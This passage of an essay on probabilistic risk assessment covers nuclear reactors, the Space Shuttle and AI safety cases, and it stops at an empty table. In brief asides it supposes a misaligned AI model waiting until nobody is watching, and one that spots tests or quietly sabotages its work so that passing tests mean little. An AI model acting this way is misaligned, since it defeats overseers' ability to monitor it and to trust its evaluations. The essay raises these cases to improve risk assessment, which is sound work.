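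Error bands that are too narrow can also make a risk look too small. The study generally reported medians, which some readers took for averages. Suppose the median of a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) is 1 in 20,000, with a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of five of it. The average is then about 1 in 12,000. If the factor should have been 20, the average is about 1 in 4,000, with the same median. Anyone who accepted both the study's median and the reviewers' complaint that its error bands were too narrow should therefore have been considerably more worried than the headline figure alone warranted.

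It's hard to say who believed the headline figure. Rasmussen's team relied on engineers' subjective probabilities for many individual steps. Lewis and colleagues thought this was reasonable, and compared it with the odds at a racetrack, which are only opinions but match the results well. They noted that no one had given a subjective probability for a core melt as a whole. Rasmussen's team calculated the 1 in 20,000 from many people's beliefs about parts of a reactor, and their study did not report whether any of those people accepted the result.

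### What the regulator did with the number

In January 1979 the commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress its response. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It also told its staff to use PRA more. They could use it to compare designs or rank accidents by importance, but could not base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities. Anyone who compared nuclear risks with other risks had to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below what experience has established.

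Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. By then, American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melting in that time was at most 2.5%.

However, Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error as important sources of risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved all three. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before the accident that the commission's research and rules did not reflect the team's finding. The study's ranking of accidents was more useful than its estimate of total risk. Two major investigations of Three Mile Island recommended wider use of PRA.

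The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) made this a general policy. The commission's traditional rules are deterministic, so a plant must withstand a fixed list of accidents, with safety margins, however unlikely those accidents are. A plant also cannot rely completely on any single safeguard, a principle called defence in depth. Probabilistic risk assessment supplements these rules and can justify tightening or relaxing them. When the commission later considered numerical values for such decisions, it told its staff to treat them as a guideline and "not a hard cut-off".

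This policy lets a regulator use a number without believing it. If a PRA indicates that a second generator would halve the risk and a thicker door would hardly change it, that comparison may be right even if the total is wrong by a factor of 10. But a probabilistic safety case claims that the risk is below a threshold, which requires the total to be about right.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA had largely avoided such totals since the 1960s. Trudy Bell and Karl Esch reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 1989 that General Electric had calculated a less than 5% chance of NASA landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home safely, and that NASA's administrator thought the number could do irreparable harm. He had some reason to distrust it, since NASA went on to succeed in six of its seven attempts to land.

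The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

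Feynman describes in *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988) how he tried to find out what people believed. He asked three engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight from being completed. Two engineers gave answers equivalent to about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not put a number on it, and that he assessed reliability from past experience, quality control and engineering judgement. When Feynman pressed him, the manager said 1 in 100,000.

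The engineers' figures look like credences, since the engineers wrote them down privately and had no document to defend. The managers' figure is harder to interpret. NASA had argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A requirement can become an estimate in this way without anyone weighing the evidence. But some managers probably did believe that the Shuttle was very safe, since NASA had put two members of Congress on earlier flights and a schoolteacher on the Challenger.

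Louis Ullian's rough estimate of the risk of a Shuttle rocket failing is the most convincing example of a belief in this story, because he could explain it and he acted on it. As the safety officer at the launch range, he had to decide whether the rockets should carry explosives so that he could destroy them if they veered towards a city. Feynman reports that Ullian found five failures among 127 rockets, or about 4%. He divided this by four because he expected more care with a crewed flight, and decided that a 1% risk justified the explosives. NASA told him that the risk was closer to 1 in 100,000.

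NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia, or about one in every 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million.

Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts took their latest PRA of the Shuttle and put back the faults that engineers had already fixed. They estimated a risk of roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. So even the engineers may have been far too optimistic about the early flights. But the 1 in 10 figure also comes from a model, and may be too pessimistic. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 10, the Shuttle would have had only an 8% chance of surviving the 24 flights before Challenger's last.

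### Have reactors melted more often than predicted?

By the mid-2020s, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect about one. There have been at least five in large power reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

Suvrat Raju, in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016), compared the accident record with the much lower frequencies that the industry calculates for its reactors. He concluded that the record rules out the industry's figures with very high confidence, even if safety standards have varied a good deal between periods and countries. Thomas Cochran and Matthew McKinzie, of an American environmental group, used a wider count in testimony to the US Senate in 2011, including partial melting and fuel damage in small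 early reactors. They found 12 accidents, or about 1 per 1,200 reactor-years.

Defenders of PRA reply that these counts mix things that do not belong together. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed. One tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima, so perhaps they should count as one accident. The choice of what to count (the reference class) makes a large difference:

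| What we count | Number so far | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every melted core in a large power reactor | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | About 1 | 26% |
| American reactors only | 1 | About 0.25 | 22% |

The first row is strong evidence against 1 in 20,000, and the last two are almost no evidence against it. Counting Fukushima once is fair when measuring how often accidents happen. But the original figure was a chance per reactor, so each reactor that melted down there should count separately, even though the same flood disabled their generators. Leaving out Chernobyl is reasonable for a prediction about American designs, but anyone who chooses the reference class after the accidents can choose one that makes the prediction look more accurate.

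Defenders also argue that plants improve. Rasmussen's team found that a valve problem was the main contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, and by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it. When plants fix the problems a good PRA finds, its prediction can become obsolete, and an old accident rate may overstate the risk at a modern plant. I expect some such improvement since 1979, but nobody can confirm from the record that a new reactor's core melts less than once in a million years, because that would take millions of reactor-years.

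Industry analysts at Science Applications, Inc. made a stronger claim at the time. Their *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. That would put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 240,000, and the chance of one by the time of Three Mile Island at about 0.2%. They also thought the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (*Nuclear Technology*, 1981) cites a milder industry conclusion, that the study's error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly".

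Different analysts can also get different answers for nearly the same plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2000), an American campaign group, pointed to sister plants whose calculated risks at first differed by a factor of 13 and later by a factor of two. It also objected that risk studies assumed that ageing causes no damage, that reactor vessels cannot fail and that workers make fewer mistakes than they do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee replied that the critique's author had seen only summaries, and recommended making the full assessments easier for the public to get. The committee thought abandoning PRA would be a disservice to the country.

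### The accidents nobody listed

Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove it had considered every accident, but thought its systematic search made a significant omission unlikely. Engineers call the remaining doubt "completeness uncertainty". More data about pumps can reduce doubt about how often they fail, but it cannot reduce completeness uncertainty.

Lewis and colleagues agreed that no list of accidents could be complete in a mathematical sense. The missing accidents matter only if they add much to the total risk. By 1978 analysts had recalculated several accident sequences, but nobody had found a new one that doubled or tripled the overall risk. Some of the reviewers took this as a sign that any missing accidents added little, while others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could make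 anyone highly confident that the risk from a system as complex as a reactor was well below the limit set by experience.

That limit was not very strict. The largest commercial reactors had then run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which shows with 95% confidence only that a reactor's risk of a core melt was below about 1 in 100 a year. Any confidence that the risk was as low as 1 in 20,000 had to come from the analysis, including its list of accidents.

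Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding an entry to the list called "other", for everything that nobody has thought of, and giving it a probability. This makes the list complete, but the analyst then has to choose a number for the entry she knows least about. Before 2011, risk assessments for nuclear plants in Japan concentrated on failures inside the plant. The tsunami at Fukushima, a common cause that those assessments had largely left out, flooded most of the backup generators together.

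### Building such models for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps PRA's systematic search for hazards but does not calculate exact probabilities from past failures. Assessors consider the AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and which parts of society it could damage. They trace paths from the system to the harm and back, then assign each risk to a band and record their reasons. They follow a workbook through these steps.

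SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on risk management, has built models that do produce numbers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe how these work. For cyberattacks, the calculation is roughly

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(every step succeeds) × damage per success.

The modellers first estimate each factor from historical data, without help from AI. Experts, or language models playing experts, then estimate how the factors change for an AI model with a given score on hacking tests. Every estimate is a distribution. A computer repeatedly draws a value from each and calculates the damage, which gives a range of possible yearly losses.

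Suppose 10 groups each attempt four attacks a year, and each attack has three steps that each succeed half the time. On average, five attacks a year succeed. If an AI model raises the success rate of each step to 70%, nearly 14 succeed, so modest help at every step almost triples the number of successful attacks. Even with rough inputs, the calculation is useful because it shows that blocking one step may help defenders more than it seems.

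Jackson and several of her co-authors had earlier proposed using a Bayesian network to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set limit, such as one that would trigger a pause in deployment. Their 2026 paper compares the two approaches and draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

Lewis would have recognised many of the problems they describe. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. In the example above, if the same attempts succeed at all three steps, half of all attempts succeed instead of one in eight, and the number of successful attacks rises from five to 20. Correcting for this takes a lot of judgement, because a risk model with 10 inputs has 45 pairs that might be related.

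Completeness is an even bigger problem than it was for reactors. The models cover only a few chosen scenarios, so the workshop's participants thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can help a developer decide which safeguard to build first, but it isn't evidence that the total risk is below a threshold. Jackson and colleagues still think risk models could be evidence in a safety case. They recommend building several models with different assumptions, and they think agreement on which safeguards help most may matter more than agreement on the damage. This is close to what the nuclear regulator told its staff in 1979.

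Rasmussen's team also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because it could look up how often pumps and valves failed in reactors or other industries. An AI model has no parts with such failure records. A test score is a poor substitute because it shows what the model can do but gives little indication of how often somebody will use it to cause harm. Nobody can check the final figures for AI against past catastrophes either, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened.

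Reactors also change slowly. Rasmussen's team spent three years studying two of them in detail, and both were still much the same at the end. Lewis and colleagues objected even to applying the results to 98 other reactors without widening the error bands. A frontier AI developer may release several models during such a study, and attackers and defenders also change their methods.

The most important difference from AI may be that a pump does not plan how to get past safeguards. If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, independently, an accident gets past both 1 time in 10,000. But an attacker who can tell when the first safeguard is down can wait until then and has to get past only the second, so the chance is 1 in 100. The attacker can also learn from a failed attempt and try again. The *Reactor Safety Study* left sabotage out of its figures. For AI, deliberate misuse is one of the main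 risks, and a misaligned AI model might look for a moment when nobody is watching.

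## How does doubt about the risk model change the number?

In its safety case, the imaginary developer put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but its engineers privately put it at about 1 in 200. Anyone who knows how much the engineers trust their risk model can work out the second figure from the first.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how. A calculated risk is model-conditional, so the overall credence also has to cover the possibility that the risk model is wrong:

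P(harm) = P(harm if the risk model is right) × P(risk model right) + P(harm if it is wrong) × P(risk model wrong).

Suppose the engineers are 95% sure that the risk model is right, and think that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is wrong. Then

P(harm) = 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0051,

or about 1 in 200. Both numbers were sincere, because only the second allows for the risk model being wrong.

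About 98% of the engineers' 1 in 200 estimate comes from the possibility that the risk model is wrong. If the developer improved its safeguards until the risk model gave 1 in a million, the engineers would still say 1 in 200, unless the work also made them trust the risk model more or expect less harm if it was wrong.

Doubt about the risk model pushes the engineers' figure of 1 in 10,000 up because a figure that small has very little room to fall and a lot of room to rise. A mistake could also have overstated the danger, and Ord and colleagues accept that doubt can push an ordinary probability either way. If the model had given 10%, the same doubts would have left the figure at 10%.

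### What can be wrong with a risk model?

Every risk model is a simplification, so in a strict sense they are all wrong. Ord and colleagues ask instead whether a model is adequate, meaning close enough to reality for the purpose. They divide the question into three:

P(argument sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate if the theory is) × P(calculation correct).

Each part has failed in the past. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay also heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

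In an AI safety case, the theory might be that an AI model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use. The risk model might be a list of attack scenarios with a probability for each step. If the engineers are 98% sure of the theory, 98% sure of the scenarios and 99% sure of the arithmetic, they should be about 95% sure that all three are right.

### Where could the other two numbers come from?

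To estimate the chance that an argument is wrong, Ord and colleagues look at how often scientists make mistakes. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the calculation. One well-known safety paper for a particle collider used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the paper's figure.

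AI risk models are probably wrong more often than these rates suggest, because they are newer than particle physics and depend on what people will do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by how well people can check claims about them. If engineers can test a system directly and its behaviour is well understood, they can measure how far their simplifications are from the truth. If the system exists but nobody can test it exhaustively, they can measure this only within the range of their tests. If the system is unlike anything before it, they can't measure this at all and have to rely on argument. An AI model that is ready for release seems to be in the middle group. Its developer can check whether the risk model correctly predicts test results, but not whether it correctly predicts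 a year of real attacks.

The chance of harm if the risk model is wrong is harder to estimate. The engineers could estimate it by setting the risk model aside and using everything else they know, perhaps starting with the record of earlier AI models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that if a method has succeeded in all n attempts, someone who began with no idea how well it worked should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If developers had released 50 comparable AI models without a catastrophe, the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe would be 1 in 52, or about 2%. Using 2% instead of 10% lowers the engineers' overall figure from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 950. But a new AI model is usually more capable than the earlier ones, so the record may understate the risk.

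A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues describe a collider that ran for five years on the basis of a safety report with a significant flaw. The flaw was treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, when nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005 and still estimated the risk at less than 1 in a trillion per year.

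The overall figure depends heavily on both inputs. For a risk model that gives 1 in 10,000, it is:

| Trust in the risk model | 10% chance of harm if wrong | 1% if wrong | 0.1% if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 95% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 99% | 1 in 910 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 9,900 |

If a wrong risk model means a 10% chance of harm, the engineers would need about 99.1% trust in the model to meet the 1 in 1,000 threshold that Clymer and colleagues suggest. No one can measure trust that finely. But if a developer can show by a separate argument that the chance of harm would be 1 in 1,000 even with a badly wrong risk model, the table shows that it hardly matters whether the trust is 90% or 99%.

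That separate argument is also the best way to reduce the doubt. Physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider made three arguments, each covering the case where the previous one failed. They first argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. They then argued that black holes that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have shown them to be harmless. Finally, they argued that if this was also wrong, such black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

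Without such support, a very small number means little. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. The paper makes the same criticism as Ord and colleagues, that the estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. It is hard to see how anybody could be that sure of an argument, so the figure can only be the probability of a disaster if the argument is sound.

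### Does the doubt ever end?

The engineers' correction is also an argument that might be wrong. Correcting the 1 in 200 for this, with the same 5% doubt and 10% chance of harm, would give 1 in 102. A third round would give 1 in 70, and further rounds would approach 10%. David Hume made a similar argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where he worried that doubting our own judgement, and then doubting those doubts, would leave us believing nothing.

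But the later rounds count the same doubt again. The 5% was supposed to cover all of the engineers' doubt about the risk model. If one of them can't decide whether it should be 2% or 8%, she can use the average, because 2% gives an overall risk of about 0.21%, 8% gives about 0.81%, and these average to the same 1 in 200. This works as long as she expects the same harm in both cases. If she thinks the danger would also be greater in the 8% case, the overall risk is somewhat higher.

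Ord and colleagues also allow for the possibility that their own method is wrong. In their example, a report's risk estimate is 1 in a billion, and their method raises it to 1 in a million. Even with a 90% chance that their method is misguided and the report's figure should stand, the overall estimate is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

They also note that no argument can fully allow for the chance that it is flawed, since that would take a further argument. So a safety case can't include all the doubt about itself, however long it is. This is another reason to ask the engineers directly how likely they think the catastrophe is, since they can take the remaining doubt into account without having to argue for their answer.

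### Assuming the worst

A developer that doesn't want to guess how much harm would follow from a wrong risk model can assume the worst. British engineers did something like this less formally in the early 1990s, when assessing software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software was originally required to fail no more than 1 time in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. Regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 because the reactor also had a simpler backup system. At one stage people seemed to reason that since they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true.

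Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out when this is justified. Suppose an expert has a doubt x that the probability of failure is no worse than y, and won't say anything more. The worst case that fits what she has said is that the probability is exactly y if she is right, and that the system always fails if she is wrong. Her probability of failure is then at most

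(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If she is 99% confident that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000, this comes to 0.0101, so she can guarantee only about 1 in 100. To guarantee 1 in 1,000, she would need to be 99.91% confident in the same claim. The guaranteed figure can never be smaller than her doubt, however low the risk she claims.

This is the formula of Ord and colleagues with the chance of harm if the risk model is wrong set to 100%. For our engineers, who have 5% doubt, it gives a risk of 1 in 20. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI, counting every error by the system as the most harmful one possible. It then argues that the system is safe because it is used in a setting where a small number of even the worst actions could not do unacceptable damage.

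The engineers think the risk is 1 in 200. The 1 in 20 figure is the worst case consistent with what they have told us, so they can truthfully call it an upper bound, but it isn't their belief. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make the same point about the pessimistic probabilities in their more general version of the method, which "do not represent the assessor's beliefs *per se*". The assessor's beliefs are the few things she was willing to state, such as her 95% confidence.

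They also point out that the worst case depends on the question. The assumptions that give the highest chance of failure on the next use may not give the lowest chance of getting through the next thousand uses without failure. So if a developer publishes several conservative figures, there may be no single set of beliefs that would produce them all.

### What failure-free tests can add

Successful tests make the conservative method much less severe. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails no more than 1 time in 2,000. Before any tests, she can guarantee only a failure rate of about 1 in 95. This improves to about 1 in 1,200 after 10 tests without a failure, and about 1 in 1,700 after 50. Most of the original figure came from the possibility that the system always fails, which a few successes rule out.

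However, she can never guarantee better than 1 in 2,000 this way, even after a million successes, because she hasn't specified how likely the smaller probabilities are. She can do better if she thinks the system may have no faults. If she gives that a 50% chance, 1,000 successful tests let her guarantee about 1 in 5,300.

For very small risks, testing becomes hopeless. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and one knows nothing else about it, then

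P(it runs for another t hours without failing) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long engineers would have to wait for one failure in a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. The wait would be over a million years with one copy running, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing faults along the way doesn't help enough, because the remaining faults appear more and more rarely. For one program, they estimate that the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years to appear.

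An AI developer relying only on a clean record would need about 10,000 years without a catastrophe to estimate the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000. Counting conversations instead of years doesn't solve this problem, because a billion conversations without a catastrophe give only an even chance of getting through the next billion without one, and a popular AI model will reach the next billion quickly.

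Like the engineers who certify airliners, a developer that claims a very small risk has to rely mainly on what it believed before the tests. The credibility of the claim therefore depends more on the reasons for that belief than on the test results.

Caution also greatly increases the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad consider a claim that software has about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks. Someone who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602 successful tests to support that claim. Someone who commits to only a few features of that starting belief, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs roughly 39,000 to 47,000.

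Modern computers can run tests very quickly, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that people then have to worry more about the quality of the tests. The calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. An AI model may break the first assumption if it can recognise a test, or the second if it subtly sabotages its work, and a million successful tests would then be weak evidence.

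### Two developers who both say 1%

Suppose two developers each say there is a 1% chance that their AI system will leak confidential data at its next customer. The first has records from 10,000 similar customers, 100 of whom had a leak. The second is guessing. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is good and leaks at 1 customer in 1,000, and a 10% chance that it is bad and leaks at 91 in 1,000, so her overall estimate is 1%.

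The two developers should accept the same odds on a single bet about the next customer. But if that customer has a leak, the first developer will still put the risk for the following customer at about 1%, while the second will put it at about 8%, because she is now 91% sure that she has a bad system. Even before any leak, when both estimates are 1%, the second developer should be willing to pay much more for another round of tests.

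One response is to give a range. In work on imprecise probabilities, a set of probabilities represents a person's opinion. The bottom of the range is the highest price at which she would buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the top is the lowest price at which she would sell one. Between the two prices, she would rather not bet. The first developer might buy at 0.9 cents and sell at 1.1 cents, while the second might buy at 0.1 cents and sell at 9 cents.

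A range of opinions about a system is useful only if it excludes some possible opinions. Someone who starts by allowing all of them will never learn anything, because no evidence could change some of those opinions. Salako and Muhammad find a milder version of this problem in their own method. If an assessor specifies too little about her initial beliefs and then sees even one failure, she can't guarantee any level of reliability, however many successes she sees.

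### Belief and plausibility

Dempster–Shafer theory is another way to separate evidence from ignorance, and some of the techniques in the NASA study applied it to safety arguments. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the theory with a six-sided die. You have seen one side with a star and two blank sides, but you don't know what is on the other three.

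In the theory, your belief in a star is the degree to which your evidence supports one, which is 1/6 because you know that one of the six sides has a star. The plausibility of a star is everything the evidence doesn't rule out, which is 4/6 because two sides have no star. The gap of 3/6 is your ignorance about the three hidden sides. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have a star. Someone who thought each hidden side was equally likely to be a star or a blank would say 5/12.

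We can do the same for the engineers if they refuse to guess what happens when their risk model is wrong. Their belief in a catastrophe is 95% of 1 in 10,000, or about 1 in 10,500. Its plausibility is that figure plus the full 5% chance that the model is wrong, or about 1 in 20, the same as the conservative figure. Their credence of 1 in 200 lies between the two only because they put the chance of harm at 10% if the model is wrong.

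"Belief" is a misleading word here because it means how much the evidence supports a claim, not how likely someone thinks the claim is. If a developer announced that its belief in a catastrophe was 1 in 10,500, nearly everyone would misread that as how likely the developer thinks a catastrophe is.

The theory also has trouble with experts who disagree, or who express themselves differently. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's opinion is ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that there won't be a catastrophe, one common rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 4.2%, and another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls the variety of rules and results an important shortcoming. He suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities,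 but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. His suggestion seems right, and policymakers can follow it without adopting the rest of the theory.

### Strength of knowledge

The risk researcher Terje Aven prefers to describe the support for a number in words, and calls this support "strength of knowledge". *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view that knowledge is strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, experts broadly agree, there is enough reliable data, and people understand the subject well enough for their models to predict it. The developer with 10,000 customers could say "1%, strong knowledge", and the other could say "1%, weak knowledge".

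Hafver and colleagues go further and drop the numbers. In their method, assessors mark a claim in an assurance case true or false only when they have strong knowledge, or when they can safely treat it as an assumption because somebody can control whether it holds. Otherwise they mark it uncertain. If an argument needs that claim, its conclusion normally becomes uncertain too. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

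For a frontier AI model, this would probably mark almost every important conclusion as uncertain. That would be honest, and it would stop a developer from combining several guesses into a number that looks precise. But if a board's knowledge was weak in both cases, it would get the same answer for a risk of 1 in 50 as for 1 in a million. It should not treat those risks alike.

### The case for a single number

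Bayesians usually reply that a decision needs a single value. Suppose the board will release the AI model if the risk is below 1 in 1,000, and the engineers tell it that the risk is somewhere between 1 in 10,500 and 1 in 20. The board still has to decide, and if it releases the model, it is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 1,000. Always going by the worst figure in the range also means using a single value, 1 in 20, which nobody believes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out in discussing AI risk that people have to use rough and disputed probabilities whenever doing nothing is also a choice.

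The Bayesian can also explain the difference between the two developers who say 1% by giving each a distribution over frequencies, as Kaplan and Garrick do for reactors. The first developer's distribution is narrow and the second's is wide. The average is enough to decide about the next customer, and the width helps to decide whether to do more tests first.

I find this convincing as an account of decisions, but less so as an account of what people believe. An engineer who says 1 in 200 on Monday might say 1 in 80 on Tuesday without having learned anything new. If so, "somewhere between 1 in 50 and 1 in 500" describes her belief better than either figure.

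A range can also obscure what developers believe. "Between 1 in 10,500 and 1 in 20" follows from part of what the engineers think, but it omits their estimate of 1 in 200. Optimists will look at one end and pessimists at the other, and the developer can claim to have been right whatever happens. Lohn shows how much information can be lost this way. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, while a worried group put it at 25%. On suitable assumptions about their ignorance, both groups could have the same Dempster–Shafer belief of 0.05%, so anyone who saw only that figure would think they agreed.

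A developer that gives a range should therefore also say which number it based its decision on. Publishing the inputs would be even better. If the safety case gives 95% and 10% next to the 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who thinks 10% is far too pessimistic can replace it with 1%, get 1 in 1,700, and argue with the engineers about the change.

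## What does a formal proof leave to belief?

Suppose the imaginary developer proved mathematically that a catastrophe is impossible in its risk model. The risk stated in its safety case would fall from 1 in 10,000 to zero, but its engineers would still privately put the risk at about 1 in 200. Nearly all of their estimate comes from the possibility that the risk model is wrong, and the proof applies only if the model is right.

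### How formal verification works

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification, which is an exact statement of some property. Somebody writes the specification first. For a pump that gives a hospital patient a drug, the specification could be that the pump never delivers more than 10 ml in an hour.

Next, they write a mathematical model of the pump. The pump's software counts the millilitres it has delivered, resets the count to zero at the start of each hour, and opens the valve for another 1 ml only if the count is 9 or less.

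They then prove that the model satisfies the specification. The count starts at zero. A delivery can raise it only when it is 9 or less, and then to no more than 10. A reset can only lower it, so the count never goes above 10. Real proofs have far more steps, so people write them in a formal language and use a program called a proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, to examine every step.

The proof about the pump is correct, but the pump could still kill someone. It could deliver 10 ml just before one o'clock and another 10 ml just after. The doctors wanted a limit for any 60-minute period, but the proof covers only clock hours. The specification gap is this difference between the property somebody proved and the property people care about.

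The pump could also kill someone if its valve sticks open. Even a perfect specification would not prevent this, because the mistake is in the model, which assumes that the valve always closes after 1 ml. Engineers can discover a sticking valve by testing valves, but to find out whether they proved something about the wrong kind of hour, they have to ask the doctors which kind they meant.

### An old argument about proofs and programs

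Computer scientists and philosophers have debated since the 1970s how much a proof should make us trust a program. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to others and used the theorem in their own work, not just because somebody has written down a proof. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull.

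The usual reply is that computers can now check the proofs, which is a good answer to the complaint about dullness. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, by the team behind a verified operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware), calls checking a proof an easy problem for a computer. But a proof checker can't help turn an informal wish into a formal specification. De Millo and his co-authors also pointed out that somebody has to do this, and that the step cannot itself be formal.

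Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) describes how an American early-warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960 when its radar in Greenland detected the rising moon. Smith argued that a correctness proof relates a program to a model of the world, and that nobody can prove the model fits the world. If the designers hadn't thought of the moon, a proof that their software followed its specification would not have prevented the alarm.

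The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about a program as a mathematical object, but can learn only from experience how it behaves on a physical machine. Many computer scientists were furious. They replied that they had never claimed to prove anything about physical machines, and that engineers in every field reason with mathematical models of physical things.

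Fetzer was right that a formal proof can establish facts only about a model of a system, not about the physical system itself. A proof about a good model is still useful, as his critics argued, but how useful depends on how often its assumptions fail.

### Where verified software goes wrong

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in three verified systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers so that the service survives if one of them crashes. All three were research prototypes, with between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The researchers found 16 faults:

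| Where the fault lay | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
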